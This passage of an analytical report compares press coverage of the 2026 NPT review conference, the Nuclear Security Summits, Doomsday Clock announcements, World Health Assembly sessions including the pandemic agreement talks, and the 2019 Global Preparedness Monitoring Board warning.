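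No one seems to have published a count of articles about any of the eleven conferences. Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, analyzed the text of delegates' statements at review conferences to test whether states with and without nuclear weapons were diverging, but there is no similar analysis of newspaper coverage. No one debating how much attention the conferences drew cites accreditation figures or search data either. Accreditation figures could also mislead, because many accredited journalists may produce very little copy, as the Geneva press corps did in 1968.

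### Whether the war made the meeting news

If scheduled meetings become news when a crisis makes their subject urgent, the 2026 conference should have been the easiest one to notice. The major news agencies covered its opening and its close but disagreed on what the main story was.

The Associated Press began its opening-day report with the quarrel over Iran's vice-presidency. The version on the site of the Atlanta television station WSB-TV, *US and Iran clash over Tehran's nuclear program* (2026), explains the treaty's bargain in its last paragraph. *US, Iran clash at UN after Tehran gets nuclear non-proliferation role* (2026), which seems to be a Reuters report on the site of the Pakistani broadcaster Aaj News, also opened with the quarrel. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) and The Times of Israel's *US, Iranian officials trade barbs during UN nuclear weapons conference* did the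 same.

Agence France-Presse (AFP) had taken a wider view the day before. Bottollier-Depois (2026), in *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars*, previewed the meeting as one about the treaty in a world with several wars going on. Other outlets also led on something other than Iran:

- Dawn's *NPT signatories fear ‘looming’ risk of nuclear arms race* (2026), from a Pakistani newspaper, put the arms race first.
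- TASS's *Guterres warns of number of nuclear warheads growing globally*, from the Russian state agency, led on the rise in warheads.
- Güldoğan (2026), in *Generalni sekretar UN-a pozvao na okončanje kolektivne amnezije*, for Turkey's Anadolu agency, reported the UN Secretary-General's warning of "collective amnesia" about nuclear weapons, with no mention of Iran.
- Deutschlandfunk's *Überprüfungskonferenz des Atomwaffensperrvertrags hat begonnen* (2026), a short item on German public radio, explained the treaty and also left Iran out.
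- Jiji Press's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Meeting Kicks Off at U.N.* told Japanese readers about disarmament, the survivors of the atomic bombings and their own government's speech.

As in 1968, interest at home seems to have shaped the Japanese coverage.

Coverage of the conference's close split the same way. Lederer (2026), *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, an AP report that ABC News carried, mentioned the American-Iranian dispute in its first sentence. A later version, NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute*, put it in the headline. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026) and Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) both drew on AFP and opened with the treaty and fears of an arms race. Viet decided not to make anyone object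 in public, which may have contributed to the difference. AP's first version noted that he had not named the countries responsible, and Geo News reported that the exact reason for the failure was not yet known.

The choice of story affected what readers could learn about the treaty. Lederer called the final text "watered-down" but did not say what had been removed. The disarmament half of the bargain appears only near the end of the report, in quotations from two campaigners. The AFP versions reported that the final text no longer mentioned North Korea or called for a successor to New START. Such deletions were the main grievance of most countries without nuclear weapons during the four weeks.

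The war gave several news organisations their angle, but it is much harder to say whether it also increased coverage of the conference. News agencies routinely attend UN meetings, and some of these reports might have appeared in a quiet year with a different first paragraph. It is also unclear how much reporting of their own the large national papers and broadcasters added. The agency reports do not show whether the *New York Times*, which covered the agreement in 2010, sent anyone to the failed 2026 conference.

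Earlier conferences make it doubtful that a live crisis is enough to draw public attention. The 2022 conference met during the war in Ukraine, a few months after Vladimir Putin had put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert, and Russia blocked the outcome document over a nuclear plant that its army was occupying. If Hallam is right that the mainstream media barely covered the conference, even these events did not make it prominent. But his is one campaigner's impression, and he may be wrong.

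In 2010 there was also a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, but according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), governments dealt with it mainly outside the conference, and the Security Council was negotiating on Iran at the same time. The national newspapers still covered the conference, and two of the four headlines or summaries that survive in the press office's list are about the agreement. A surprising success seems to have been enough to make the news without a crisis. Viet said at the start of the 2026 conference that diplomacy "rarely produces the dramatic breakthroughs that capture headlines", which was true of the past three conferences.

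The 2015 and 2026 conferences are an unusually good opportunity to replace these impressions with figures, because both ran from 27 April to 22 May and ended without a document. A researcher could use a newspaper archive to compare the treaty's share of coverage during those four weeks in both years, and then in the same weeks of years without a conference. Articles that mention Iran but not the treaty would need to be counted separately, because otherwise the war would dominate the 2026 figures.

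## The Doomsday Clock and the Nuclear Security Summits

The treaty review conference is one of several nuclear events scheduled in advance. Every January, a panel of scientists sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock, to show how near the world is to catastrophe. Between 2010 and 2016, national leaders also held four Nuclear Security Summits on keeping nuclear bomb materials away from terrorists. Both are reputed to draw more coverage than the treaty conferences. If this is true, editors' dislike of nuclear subjects can't fully explain why the treaty conferences get so little attention.

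### Two nuclear meetings in the spring of 2010

President Barack Obama proposed the first Nuclear Security Summit in a speech in Prague in April 2009. The summits dealt with securing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, a narrower subject than the treaty's. A bomb requires one or the other, and dozens of countries held at least one of them in research reactors or military stores, not always well guarded. Leaders met in Washington in April 2010, Seoul in March 2012, The Hague in March 2014 and Washington again in the spring of 2016. Forty-seven countries took part in the first summit and more than fifty in each of the others, though Russia did not attend the last.

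Each summit produced a communiqué, a legally non-binding joint statement that officials had mostly negotiated beforehand. Governments also made their own pledges, such as giving up a stock of uranium, which did not require other countries' consent. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges that the rest could ignore.

The first summit opened on 12 April 2010, three weeks before that year's treaty review conference. During both events, the Pew Research Center's Project for Excellence in Journalism was compiling a weekly index of American news coverage. Each week's index covered about 1,100 stories from 52 outlets across newspapers, websites, television and radio. It measured each subject's share of total space or airtime rather than its share of the number of stories.

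Pew Research Center's *Wall Street, Nukes and a Volcano Top the News* (2010) ranks nuclear policy third in the week of the summit, with 7 per cent of news coverage. The economy had 16 per cent, and the Icelandic volcano that grounded Europe's aircraft also had 7 per cent. Almost all of the nuclear coverage was about the summit, and a small part was about a new arms treaty between the United States and Russia. A week earlier, the summit was not among the ten biggest stories, according to RBR (2010), an American broadcasting trade site that published the results of Pew's news index.

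The review conference received much less coverage. Pew Research Center's *A Failed Terror Attack Tops a Grim Week of News* (2010) lists the five biggest stories of its opening week, 3 to 9 May, as a failed car bombing in New York, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the economy, floods in Tennessee and the British election. The fuller table that RBR printed for that week has no entry for the conference, even in the separate top tens for newspapers, websites, network television, cable and radio. The closest entry is Iran, with 2 per cent, some of which was conference coverage because Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, had come to New York to speak there. The conference was not among the top five stories in its second week either, according to Pew Research Center.

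Other news left much less room for the conference in May than for the summit in April. The three biggest stories of the conference's opening week took 58 per cent of the news, while the three biggest stories other than the summit took 29 per cent in April. A rough way to correct for this is to compare each event's share of the remaining coverage. The summit got 7 of the remaining 71 percentage points, or about 10 per cent. Even if all the Iran coverage were about the conference, it would have got 2 of the remaining 42, or about 5 per cent. On these rounded figures, the crowded week explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

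These are American figures for a summit that the American president hosted, and Pew Research Center notes that reporters were calling it the largest gathering of world leaders in the United States, outside the UN, since 1948. Later summits lacked that novelty. The figures cover one week in 2010, so they don't show whether the summits in Seoul and The Hague drew as much coverage, or what happened to attention after 2016, when the leaders stopped meeting and left the work to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which holds conferences for ministers. Coverage may well have fallen, but that is an inference. The first summit's effect appears to have been brief, since three weeks later Iran was the only subject in the index's top ten with an obvious link to nuclear policy.

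### A number every January

The Doomsday Clock belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a non-profit magazine that Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists at the University of Chicago founded in 1945. Two years later, the Bulletin introduced the Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. According to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), its Science and Security Board sets the time each year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The Bulletin counts 27 changes since 1947. In the latest, on 27 January 2026, the board moved the hand from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

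Members of the board announce the new time at a live-streamed news conference, usually in Washington. In 2026 the Bulletin's members also gave an initial demonstration the Friday before, according to *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons*, an Associated Press report in The Journal.

The publicity starts well before the announcement. The Bulletin briefs dozens of advocacy groups and gives them images to post, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. For the 2025 announcement, it also worked with ReThink Media, which trains campaigners to deal with the press. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *89 Seconds to Midnight* (2025) mentions three workshops, on finding a local angle, giving interviews and writing opinion pieces. Some publications also run stories in advance, as *Popular Mechanics* and the *Chicago Tribune* did in 2026, according to the Bulletin's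 *2025 Annual Report*.

Most figures on media coverage of the Clock announcements come from the Bulletin or its partners. Physicians for Social Responsibility reported nearly 12,000 media stories within days of the 2023 announcement, without naming a source for the number. A count like this probably includes the same agency report many times. In 2026, for instance, AccuWeather carried CNN's story, Rogers (2026), *Doomsday Clock 2026*, and The Weather Network's *Atomic scientists set 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever* (2026) drew on Reuters. This repetition extends the story's reach, because people who visit a weather site for the forecast would not otherwise see news about nuclear arsenals. But the count does not measure the announcement's share of all news coverage.

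The Bulletin reports that people view the Clock statement more than a million times each year. Its most-read article of 2024, on the number of people killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, had 385,000 views. In 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, its most-read article was about the bombing of one of those sites and had about 430,000 views. On this website, then, the yearly Clock statement seems to draw at least twice as many views as the leading article about a war. These are the Bulletin's own figures, and page views don't show how much anyone read.

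The best evidence that the Clock makes news on its own is the coverage it received in years when the hand did not move. The board left it at two minutes in January 2019, and the Bulletin's *Annual Report 2018* lists stories or opinion pieces in twelve outlets, including the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the BBC and Fox News. The Bulletin's own leaders wrote two of the opinion pieces. The hand did not move in 2024 either, and Axios' *Doomsday Clock will stay at 90 seconds to midnight for second year* (2024) reported the decision. The *Times* and the *Post* also covered the 2010 review conference, but that conference had produced an agreement.

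A measurement supports the summit's reputation, at least for 2010. The Clock's reputation is very likely deserved, though its share of news coverage is unknown.

### What each event offers a reporter

| | Doomsday Clock | Nuclear Security Summit | Treaty review conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | Every two years, four times in all | About every five years |
| Length | One news conference | About two days | About four weeks |
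| Who usually attends | Scientists and former officials | Heads of state and government | Ministers at the start, then diplomats |
| News on the day | A time, and the change since last year | Pledges by named countries | Speeches at the start, a text or no text at the end |
| Who can block the result | Nobody outside the Bulletin | Nobody, in the case of a national pledge | Any party, under the custom of consensus |

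John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor-in-chief, writes in its *Annual Report 2017* that the quality of a magazine story is its subject's importance multiplied by its interest value. He adds, "Without something of interest, there is no story, no matter how important the information." By that rule of thumb, a treaty conference scores high on importance but close to zero on interest for most of its four weeks.

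Each Clock announcement produces a result, and the Bulletin can present any result as alarming. When the hand did not move in 2019, the Bulletin's president, Rachel Bronson, called the setting "a stark warning" and not a sign of stability, as NTI's *Risky Business* reports. When the hand moved by one second in 2025, the board said that even one second indicated extreme danger. A reporter can write either story in an hour, with last year's number for comparison. By contrast, a reporter at the 2026 treaty conference could find the most important changes to the draft only by comparing versions.

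The summit gave journalists more substantial news, including decisions that were already final. Pew Research Center found that announcements drove much of the coverage, such as the agreements by Chile, Ukraine and Canada to give up stocks of enriched uranium. Reporters also asked whether the summit would have any lasting effect, and what Obama was conceding to get agreements. The *Wall Street Journal* reported his meeting on the eve of the summit with Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan. Human rights activists accused Nazarbayev of repression, while American officials praised him for giving up the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had left in his country.

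The three events differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most. Governments could easily copy the summit's national pledges at a treaty conference, but they could not copy the Clock's freedom from vetoes. The scientists who set the Clock only have to agree among themselves, not with the countries they criticise. A short format also has a weakness, because the attention it gets depends on a single day. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Timekeeper* describes Bronson on stage on 23 January 2020, during an American impeachment trial and Australian wildfires, in the week that China confirmed that a new coronavirus was spreading between people.

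### Coverage of the leader or the symbol

A leader can attract reporters to a nuclear meeting without interesting them in its subject, as Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, did on the opening day of the four-week treaty review conference in 2010. That day's item on PBS NewsHour was about Western criticism of Iran's nuclear stance and Ahmadinejad's accusations against the United States. Democracy Now! reported his exchange with the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton. He was among the week's five leading newsmakers in Pew's index, which counts people who feature in at least half of a story, although he met that standard in only 1 per cent of stories.

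It is harder to say whether the Washington summit had the same problem. Obama was the lead newsmaker in 8 per cent of that week's stories, down from 9 per cent the week before, even though he was hosting dozens of foreign leaders. None of the visiting leaders was among the top five newsmakers. These figures count slightly against the objection, but they do not separate stories about the summit from stories about Obama's other activities that week.

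Coverage of an earlier meeting in Moscow between Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, supports the objection more directly. Ploughshares' *Media Coverage of Moscow Summit Misses the Mark* summarises a survey in which ReThink Media found that most American news stories lacked the background needed to understand the arms negotiations as steps towards greater security. Ploughshares funds work on arms control and wanted reporters to present the negotiations that way, so its standard for good coverage partly reflected its own aims. Negotiations between two presidents over arsenals also differ from a discussion among 47 countries about unsecured uranium. Still, the complaint resembles the 1968 newspaper study's findings on Geneva.

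The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever* describes each setting of the Clock as the board's "best guess" and complains that the media treat it as major news. The board now weighs climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence along with nuclear weapons, so a reader who sees that the hand has moved four seconds cannot tell which danger grew. AccuWeather filed its 2026 report under climate. Because some of the Clock's coverage is not about nuclear weapons, its lead over the treaty conferences in nuclear coverage is smaller than it looks.

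There is little evidence of what the public understands by the Clock, but some comes from a Chicago museum that put on an exhibition about it in 2017. When independent evaluators asked a visitor why the Clock existed, the answer was "to keep a sense of urgency in people". Asked what was new to them, a visitor mentioned that the Bulletin was still involved. The Bulletin selected these replies for its annual report, and the visitors had just seen a whole exhibition, so people who only read a headline probably learn less.

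Daniel Holz, who chairs the board, told Common Dreams that the Clock's purpose is "to start a global conversation", and the organisers do not claim that the number informs anyone by itself. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) presents the Clock as a metaphor and a call to action, not an attempt to spread fear. The full statement, including its recommendations, is available online. Governments occasionally respond to the Clock. The Bulletin's *2023 Doomsday Clock mentions* includes a Reuters story headlined "Kremlin expresses alarm over 'Doomsday Clock'", published in a year when Russia's nuclear threats were one of the board's reasons for moving the hand.

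Jerry Brown, the former governor of California who became the Bulletin's executive chair in 2018, was dissatisfied with the result. At the January 2019 news conference, he asked why more people were not worried about nuclear weapons. In the annual report that lists the twelve outlets, he complained that journalists "endlessly follow tweets" and chase clicks.

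## The World Health Assembly before and after COVID-19

Reporters covering the World Health Assembly have dozens of agenda items to follow, compared with one number a year from the Doomsday Clock. In May 2026 the assembly's members adopted more than 20 decisions and 13 resolutions in six days. The assembly meets every year, so sessions held under quite different conditions can be compared. Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo during the 2019 session, COVID-19 forced the 2020 session online, and the 2026 session opened the day after the WHO declared an international emergency.

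### A meeting about the whole of health

Health ministers and senior officials from the WHO's 194 member states attend the World Health Assembly, along with outside organisations that the WHO recognises. The 2019 session ran for nine days. According to KEI (2026), an American group that campaigns on access to medicines, delegates debate and approve most texts in two committees before the full Assembly formally adopts them. In 2026 an outside organisation could speak on an item for 60 seconds, or for two minutes on behalf of five or more groups.

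The agenda is wide because the WHO deals with health in general and governments propose topics of their own. In 2026 Egypt led four resolutions, on stroke, drug safety, precision medicine and the remote reading of medical scans. Resolutions also add items to later agendas, since they usually require the WHO to report back. The drug safety resolution, which updated a framework from 1963, requires reports in 2028, 2030 and 2032.

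Much of this can easily be followed remotely. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) page offered live video of the sessions with interpretation in six languages. Activists trained by the People's Health Movement (2026) analyse the agenda, brief smaller delegations and report on the debates. Some drafting groups still meet in private, but closed meetings cannot explain why a reporter missed the public sessions in 2026, as they could for the Geneva correspondents of 1968.

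### May 2019, the last session before COVID-19

*WHA 2019 Top Issues* (New, 2019) previewed the 2019 session for the specialist news site Health Policy Watch eleven days beforehand. Delegates had about fifty reports to consider, three of them on health emergencies. One came from an independent committee that oversees the WHO's emergencies programme, one covered the programme's own work, and one dealt with the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries detect and report outbreaks. Delegates had no resolution on emergencies to negotiate, and the Assembly only had to take note of two of the three reports.

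The independent committee reported that it was very concerned about funding gaps and exhausted staff in the Congo, where Ebola had been spreading since August 2018. But an Italian proposal to make drug prices and research costs public had, in New's words, "attracted all of the attention" beforehand. Ministers expected to talk mainly about universal health coverage, and the WHO was asking for permission to raise its spending limit by 8 per cent.

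Another item, the sharing of influenza viruses, looks much more important now than it did then. Countries had begun to regulate exports of these viruses under the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources. The head of the drug industry's international federation told New that this was delaying the exchange of samples, which manufacturers need for vaccines. In January, the WHO's Executive Board had failed to agree on how to proceed. By 2026, a broader version of the same dispute, covering pathogens with pandemic potential, was holding up an entire treaty.

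New's preview is good evidence of what specialists expected, but not of what newspapers printed. The people New quotes, including a Swiss ambassador and representatives of health charities and the drug industry, all had business at the Assembly. 2019 is also an imperfect baseline for a year without a crisis, because New described emergencies as a high-profile subject due to Ebola, though the WHO had decided in April not to declare an international emergency. The outbreak interested specialists but had not given delegates a major decision on preparedness to make, and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's first report was still four months away.

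### May 2020, two days online

The 2020 session lasted two days, 18 and 19 May. Governments postponed most of the agenda until November and adopted one main resolution, on the response to COVID-19. In it, they asked the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to begin an independent evaluation of the international response. The evaluation was supposed to include recommendations for improving preparedness for the next pandemic.

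Reporters also had a quarrel between China and the United States to write about. China's president, Xi Jinping, spoke at the opening and pledged $2 billion over two years to fight COVID-19. That night Donald Trump published a letter to Tedros threatening to make his temporary freeze on American funding permanent. Taiwan had wanted to attend as an observer, which China opposed, but Taiwan's supporters agreed to postpone the question until later in the year.

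Australia had angered China by calling for an inquiry into the origins of the pandemic, and the evaluation became part of that dispute. The dispute probably took up much of the coverage, but this is an inference from the events. Even with a full set of articles, it would be difficult to separate coverage of the politics from coverage of preparedness. Some readers may have learned that governments had ordered the evaluation only from an article about China's relations with Australia.

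The 2020 session drew attention partly because of the pandemic and partly because it had a single main subject, a short programme and national leaders taking part. The first Nuclear Security Summit, in 2010, had the same three advantages and was among the biggest American news stories of its week, even though there was no emergency.

### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

In December 2021 the WHO's members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They had promised to finish by the 2024 Assembly but could not agree on key provisions, according to *Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations*. The 2024 Assembly extended the treaty deadline to the 2025 Assembly. It also amended the International Health Regulations, adding a "pandemic emergency" as a more urgent warning than the existing international emergency.

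The Assembly met the new deadline, adopting the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 while the United States was preparing to leave the organisation. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (Deol, Hannon and colleagues, 2025) calls the 35-article text a landmark but argues that its success depends on whether governments carry it out and are held to account.

No government can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and the genetic sequence. Laboratories and companies would use them to develop vaccines, tests and treatments, and then share those products, or other benefits, with countries that need them. The WHO describes the two halves of this exchange as being "on equal footing".

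The hardest question is when a company that uses a sample or a sequence becomes legally obliged to give something in return. At the 2026 Assembly, many developing countries wanted users to sign a binding contract before receiving either, and wanted a way to trace what each user did with it. Namibia objected to a draft in which countries "shall" provide access while benefits are "options", warning that "we will have written inequity into international law with our own hands". Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, blame the delay largely on rich countries' reluctance to accept such contracts. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours the contracts.

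A related dispute is over anonymous access to genetic sequences, which developed countries wanted in the July 2026 talks, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. The objection is that nobody can demand vaccines from a company without knowing that it used the sequence. But researchers already download many sequences from open databases without signing a contract, and new paperwork could slow them down in the first days of an outbreak. Norway told the Assembly that the system had to leave room for strong research and development. Some negotiators proposed a compromise with one open and one closed route to the data, which Pakistan attacked as a way to protect a handful of manufacturers.

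In November the African Group proposed that countries or regions keep control of samples and data. Under the plan, a manufacturer would sign one agreement with a country or regional hub for access to data and another with the WHO for sharing benefits, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

| Date | Progress on the agreement |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Governments agree to negotiate |
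| May–June 2024 | They miss the deadline but amend the health regulations |
| 20 May 2025 | The Assembly adopts the agreement without the annex |
| July 2025 | Talks on the annex begin |
| 1 May 2026 | Negotiators agree that they need more time |
| 19 May 2026 | The Assembly extends the talks to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026 |
| July and September 2026 | Two more rounds end without consensus |
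| 2–13 November 2026 | A ninth round ends with progress but no finished text |

Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an AFP report on the November round, says that negotiators will meet again in January, February and March and still aim to have the annex ready for the May 2027 Assembly. That timetable makes a special session in 2026 very unlikely, and the agreement therefore still binds no country a year and a half after its adoption.

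### Ebola and the 2026 session

If crises bring the Assembly press coverage, conditions in May 2026 were close to ideal. On 17 May, Tedros declared an outbreak of Ebola in the Congo and Uganda an international emergency, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). He was the first Director-General to do so before convening the usual emergency committee. The strain had no approved vaccine or treatment. Spain and the WHO had also just evacuated the MV Hondius, a cruise ship with a hantavirus outbreak on board. The Assembly opened on 18 May, the day after the Ebola declaration.

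Reports from the opening led with the outbreaks. Hindustan Times' *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026) named both in its first sentence. It mentioned the stalled annex only after a surprise speech by Spain's prime minister, the WHO's budget cuts and the Assembly's latest refusal to discuss a seat for Taiwan. allAfrica's *WHO Assembly Opens Under Shadow of Ebola, Hantavirus and Funding Cuts* also left the annex until late in the article. The next day, the Nigerian news site The Whistler used Tedros's remarks at the Assembly in *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*, a report entirely about Ebola.

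When the meeting closed, the Kenyan broadcaster KBC's *WHO chief calls for urgent Ebola action, pandemic preparedness* also led with Ebola and listed the resolutions. These examples show how some journalists framed the meeting but not how many covered it.

Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports that most of the decisions and resolutions governments adopted that week "went unnoticed." This is a specialist reporter's impression, not a count. In the article's main example, the Assembly revised its code on the international recruitment of health workers for the first time in 16 years and extended its recommendations to pandemics and other emergencies. During COVID-19, several rich countries had stepped up their recruitment of nurses and doctors from poorer countries whose own hospitals were under strain. Even a decision with an obvious bearing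 on pandemics could attract little attention in a week when Ebola was in the headlines.

Reporters also had other events to cover. The United States was absent for the first time, Argentina was trying to leave the WHO, and delegates argued about the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. A crisis can bring reporters to a meeting, but many of the stories there are easier to explain than a recruitment code.

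The annex had a different problem, which was timing. Negotiators announced on 1 May that they would not finish. Reuters reported it that day, according to ASCP's *WHO Delays Pandemic Treaty Due To Dispute Over Pathogen-Sharing Rules* (2026), a news summary for American pathologists. The delay had been public for eighteen days when the Assembly formally extended the talks on 19 May.

The outbreak did help bring the treaty into the news later in the year. On 2 November, as the ninth round of talks began, Euronews reported Tedros's argument that recent outbreaks made it urgent to finish the agreement, and tagged the report with both Ebola and hantavirus (Euronews, *WHO chief*, 2026). By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 Ebola cases and 5,400 deaths. The crisis explanation seems right about the treaty, but a negotiating round could draw attention as well as an Assembly could.

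Media attention to an outbreak may depend less on its size than on who it affects. On the day of the Ebola declaration, a post on the health information forum HIFA (2026) complained that the media were concentrating on the cruise ship while a potentially much more serious situation developed in Africa. This is one person's complaint, and the opening-day reports put Ebola first. The 2019 session also met during an Ebola outbreak in the Congo, but that year there was no declared emergency or stricken cruise ship, and there was a vaccine, which health workers had already given to more than 111,000 people. Comparing the Assembly's share of coverage in the two years would show whether the 2026 session drew more attention, but not which of these differences was responsible.

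*Content analysis of press coverage during the H1N1 influenza pandemic in Germany* categorised 140 newspaper articles from ten dates. The seven dates in June and July 2009 produced 124 articles, about 18 a day, while the three in August 2010, at the end of the pandemic, produced 16, about five a day. The study coded 111 of the 140 articles as giving no information about the virus or the disease. These figures describe coverage of an outbreak, so they don't show how much coverage an Assembly adds, but they suggest that heavy coverage of a health crisis may teach readers little about it.

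### False claims and real objections

The pandemic agreement also attracted unwanted attention. In late May 2022, during that year's Assembly, Vitelli (2022) reported in *Double Check* that prominent influencers were warning their followers of a plan to hand national sovereignty to the WHO. One tweet had about 9,500 likes. The German broadcaster DW reported that misleading posts flooded social media after negotiators published a first draft in February 2023.

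Such claims often followed the Assembly's calendar. In April 2024, PolitiFact examined a Facebook video which claimed that the WHO wanted the United States to approve the accord "by this May" and could then impose lockdowns and mask mandates. The post sent viewers to a petition to "Defund the WHO". *Pandemic Agreement falsehoods resurface following WHO vote* (Atkinson, 2025) found that the claims returned in Australia after the vote in May 2025. Annie Lab (2025) found posts that confused adoption with signature and listed countries that had supposedly "signed". A fixed date gives journalists a reason to write about a treaty and its opponents a deadline to campaign around.

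The central claim is false. Article 22(2), as quoted in *WHO Pandemic Agreement sovereignty takeover conspiracy* on Kris Yotam's wiki, denies the WHO's secretariat "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, specifically including vaccination mandates and lockdowns. The fact checks cannot establish how many people believed otherwise, or whether the claims lost the agreement any government's support. The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Resurfaced conspiracy theory falsely claims*, an alert for American health officials, rated the impact as medium.

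Some rebuttals erred in the other direction by understating the treaty's legal force. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, and although a country is free to stay out, one that ratifies will take on obligations, as with any treaty. Yet the same alert suggests telling people that the treaty is voluntary and amounts to a list of recommendations, and Atkinson concludes that it has no effect on a nation's sovereignty or laws. Telling suspicious readers that the text is merely advice is a poor way to win their trust, because the WHO's own website contradicts it.

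Critics have more serious objections than the viral posts suggest. In April 2024 several members of Israel's parliament wrote to the prime minister and two other ministers, complaining that the WHO would gain broad powers without prior consent from parliament or the government. *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective* describes the letter alongside the conspiracy theories. The letter's warning that the WHO could intervene in domestic policy does not fit the agreement that governments later adopted, but its objection about consent is fair. That objection applies more strongly to the amended health regulations than to the agreement, because governments must choose to ratify the agreement, whereas changes to the regulations bind any member state that does not reject them within a set period. A parliament can therefore miss its chance to object simply because nobody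 told it about the changes.

The United Arab Emirates and Burkina Faso also invoked sovereignty in the 2026 Assembly's debate on the annex, but to defend countries' rights over the pathogens found on their territory. They wanted tighter rules on the companies that use those pathogens, while the viral posts warned that the agreement was already too strong.

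## The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's warnings

The World Health Assembly of May 2019 had no major decision to make on preparedness. Four months later the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), a panel of experts and former politicians, published a report warning that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill tens of millions of people. Large news organisations on several continents covered the report within two days, although people often say that nobody noticed the warning. On 31 December, Chinese authorities reported the first cluster of what became COVID-19.

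### A board that can only advise

After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the UN Secretary-General set up a task force on global health crises. The WHO and the World Bank built on its work when they convened the Board in May 2018, for an initial term of five years. Its 15 members served in a personal capacity. The co-chairs were Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway and former head of the WHO, and Elhadj As Sy, who ran the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. According to *WHO, World Bank Convene First Meeting Of Global Preparedness Monitoring Board*, a digest from the American health policy research organisation KFF, members already planned at their first meeting in September 2018 to publish in September 2019, so the warning was scheduled a year in advance.

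GPMB's *A World at Risk* (2019) lists the Board's three tasks as assessing how well the world can protect itself, identifying gaps, and pressing leaders to fill them. The Board cannot force governments to act. The WHO houses its secretariat, and the German government and three private organisations, including the Gates Foundation, paid for it. Neither the WHO nor the World Bank has to agree with the Board's findings.

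### The warning and the seven demands

The Board took as its model the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed as many as 50 million people, or 2.8 per cent of the world's population. It estimated that a similar disease would now kill 50 to 80 million, in a world with four times as many people and "travel times anywhere in the world less than 36 hours". At the 1918 death rate, the toll would be more than 200 million, so the Board was presumably allowing for better medicine.

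The World Bank estimated that a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 would cost US$3 trillion, or up to 4.8 per cent of the world's economic output, and that a moderate one would cost 2.2 per cent. The Board's foreword rounded the higher figure to "nearly 5%", the number most newspapers used.

COVID-19 was less deadly than this scenario but much more expensive. Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness* reports that Tedros put the toll at more than 20 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023 and the economic loss at more than US$10 trillion. The two estimates of economic loss may cover different numbers of years, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the 2019 figure was too low, even though critics could easily have called it alarmist at the time.

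The Board made seven demands and attached to each at least one test that leaders were supposed to meet by September 2020.

| Who had to act | Main demand | One test for September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | Pay for preparedness from national budgets and carry out the International Health Regulations | Every country that had assessed its capacities by July 2019 has a costed plan and has begun to carry it out |
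| G7, G20, G77 and regional organisations | Keep their earlier promises | They monitor their own commitments |
| All countries | Build strong systems under a senior national coordinator | The 59 countries with national plans have named a coordinator |
| Countries, donors and international institutions | Prepare for a lethal respiratory pandemic | Donors and countries have set timelines for a universal influenza vaccine |
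| International Monetary Fund, World Bank and similar bodies | Treat pandemics as an economic risk | Their regular country assessments cover preparedness |
| Aid donors | Give the poorest countries more money to prepare | The WHO's emergency contingency fund receives US$100 million a year |
| United Nations | Coordinate better | It has run at least two system-wide exercises, one of them on a deliberate release |

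Specialists had reservations about the report. CIDRAP's *Experts detail global pandemic readiness gaps, offer steps*, from a news service at the University of Minnesota, quotes two of them. Ali Khan, a public health dean in Nebraska, wrote on Twitter that the main message was not new. He noted that the Board had not called for a new preparedness fund or a senior UN official for health, and that he could find no clear new task for the WHO beyond another reorganisation. Michael Osterholm, who directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP, praised the report but said it lacked targets for what governments should invest in, apart from public health infrastructure. He wanted them to plan for interruptions in the supply of 151 lifesaving drugs, since shortages could kill more people than the virus. He called China "ground zero for preparedness" because so many drug ingredients were made there.

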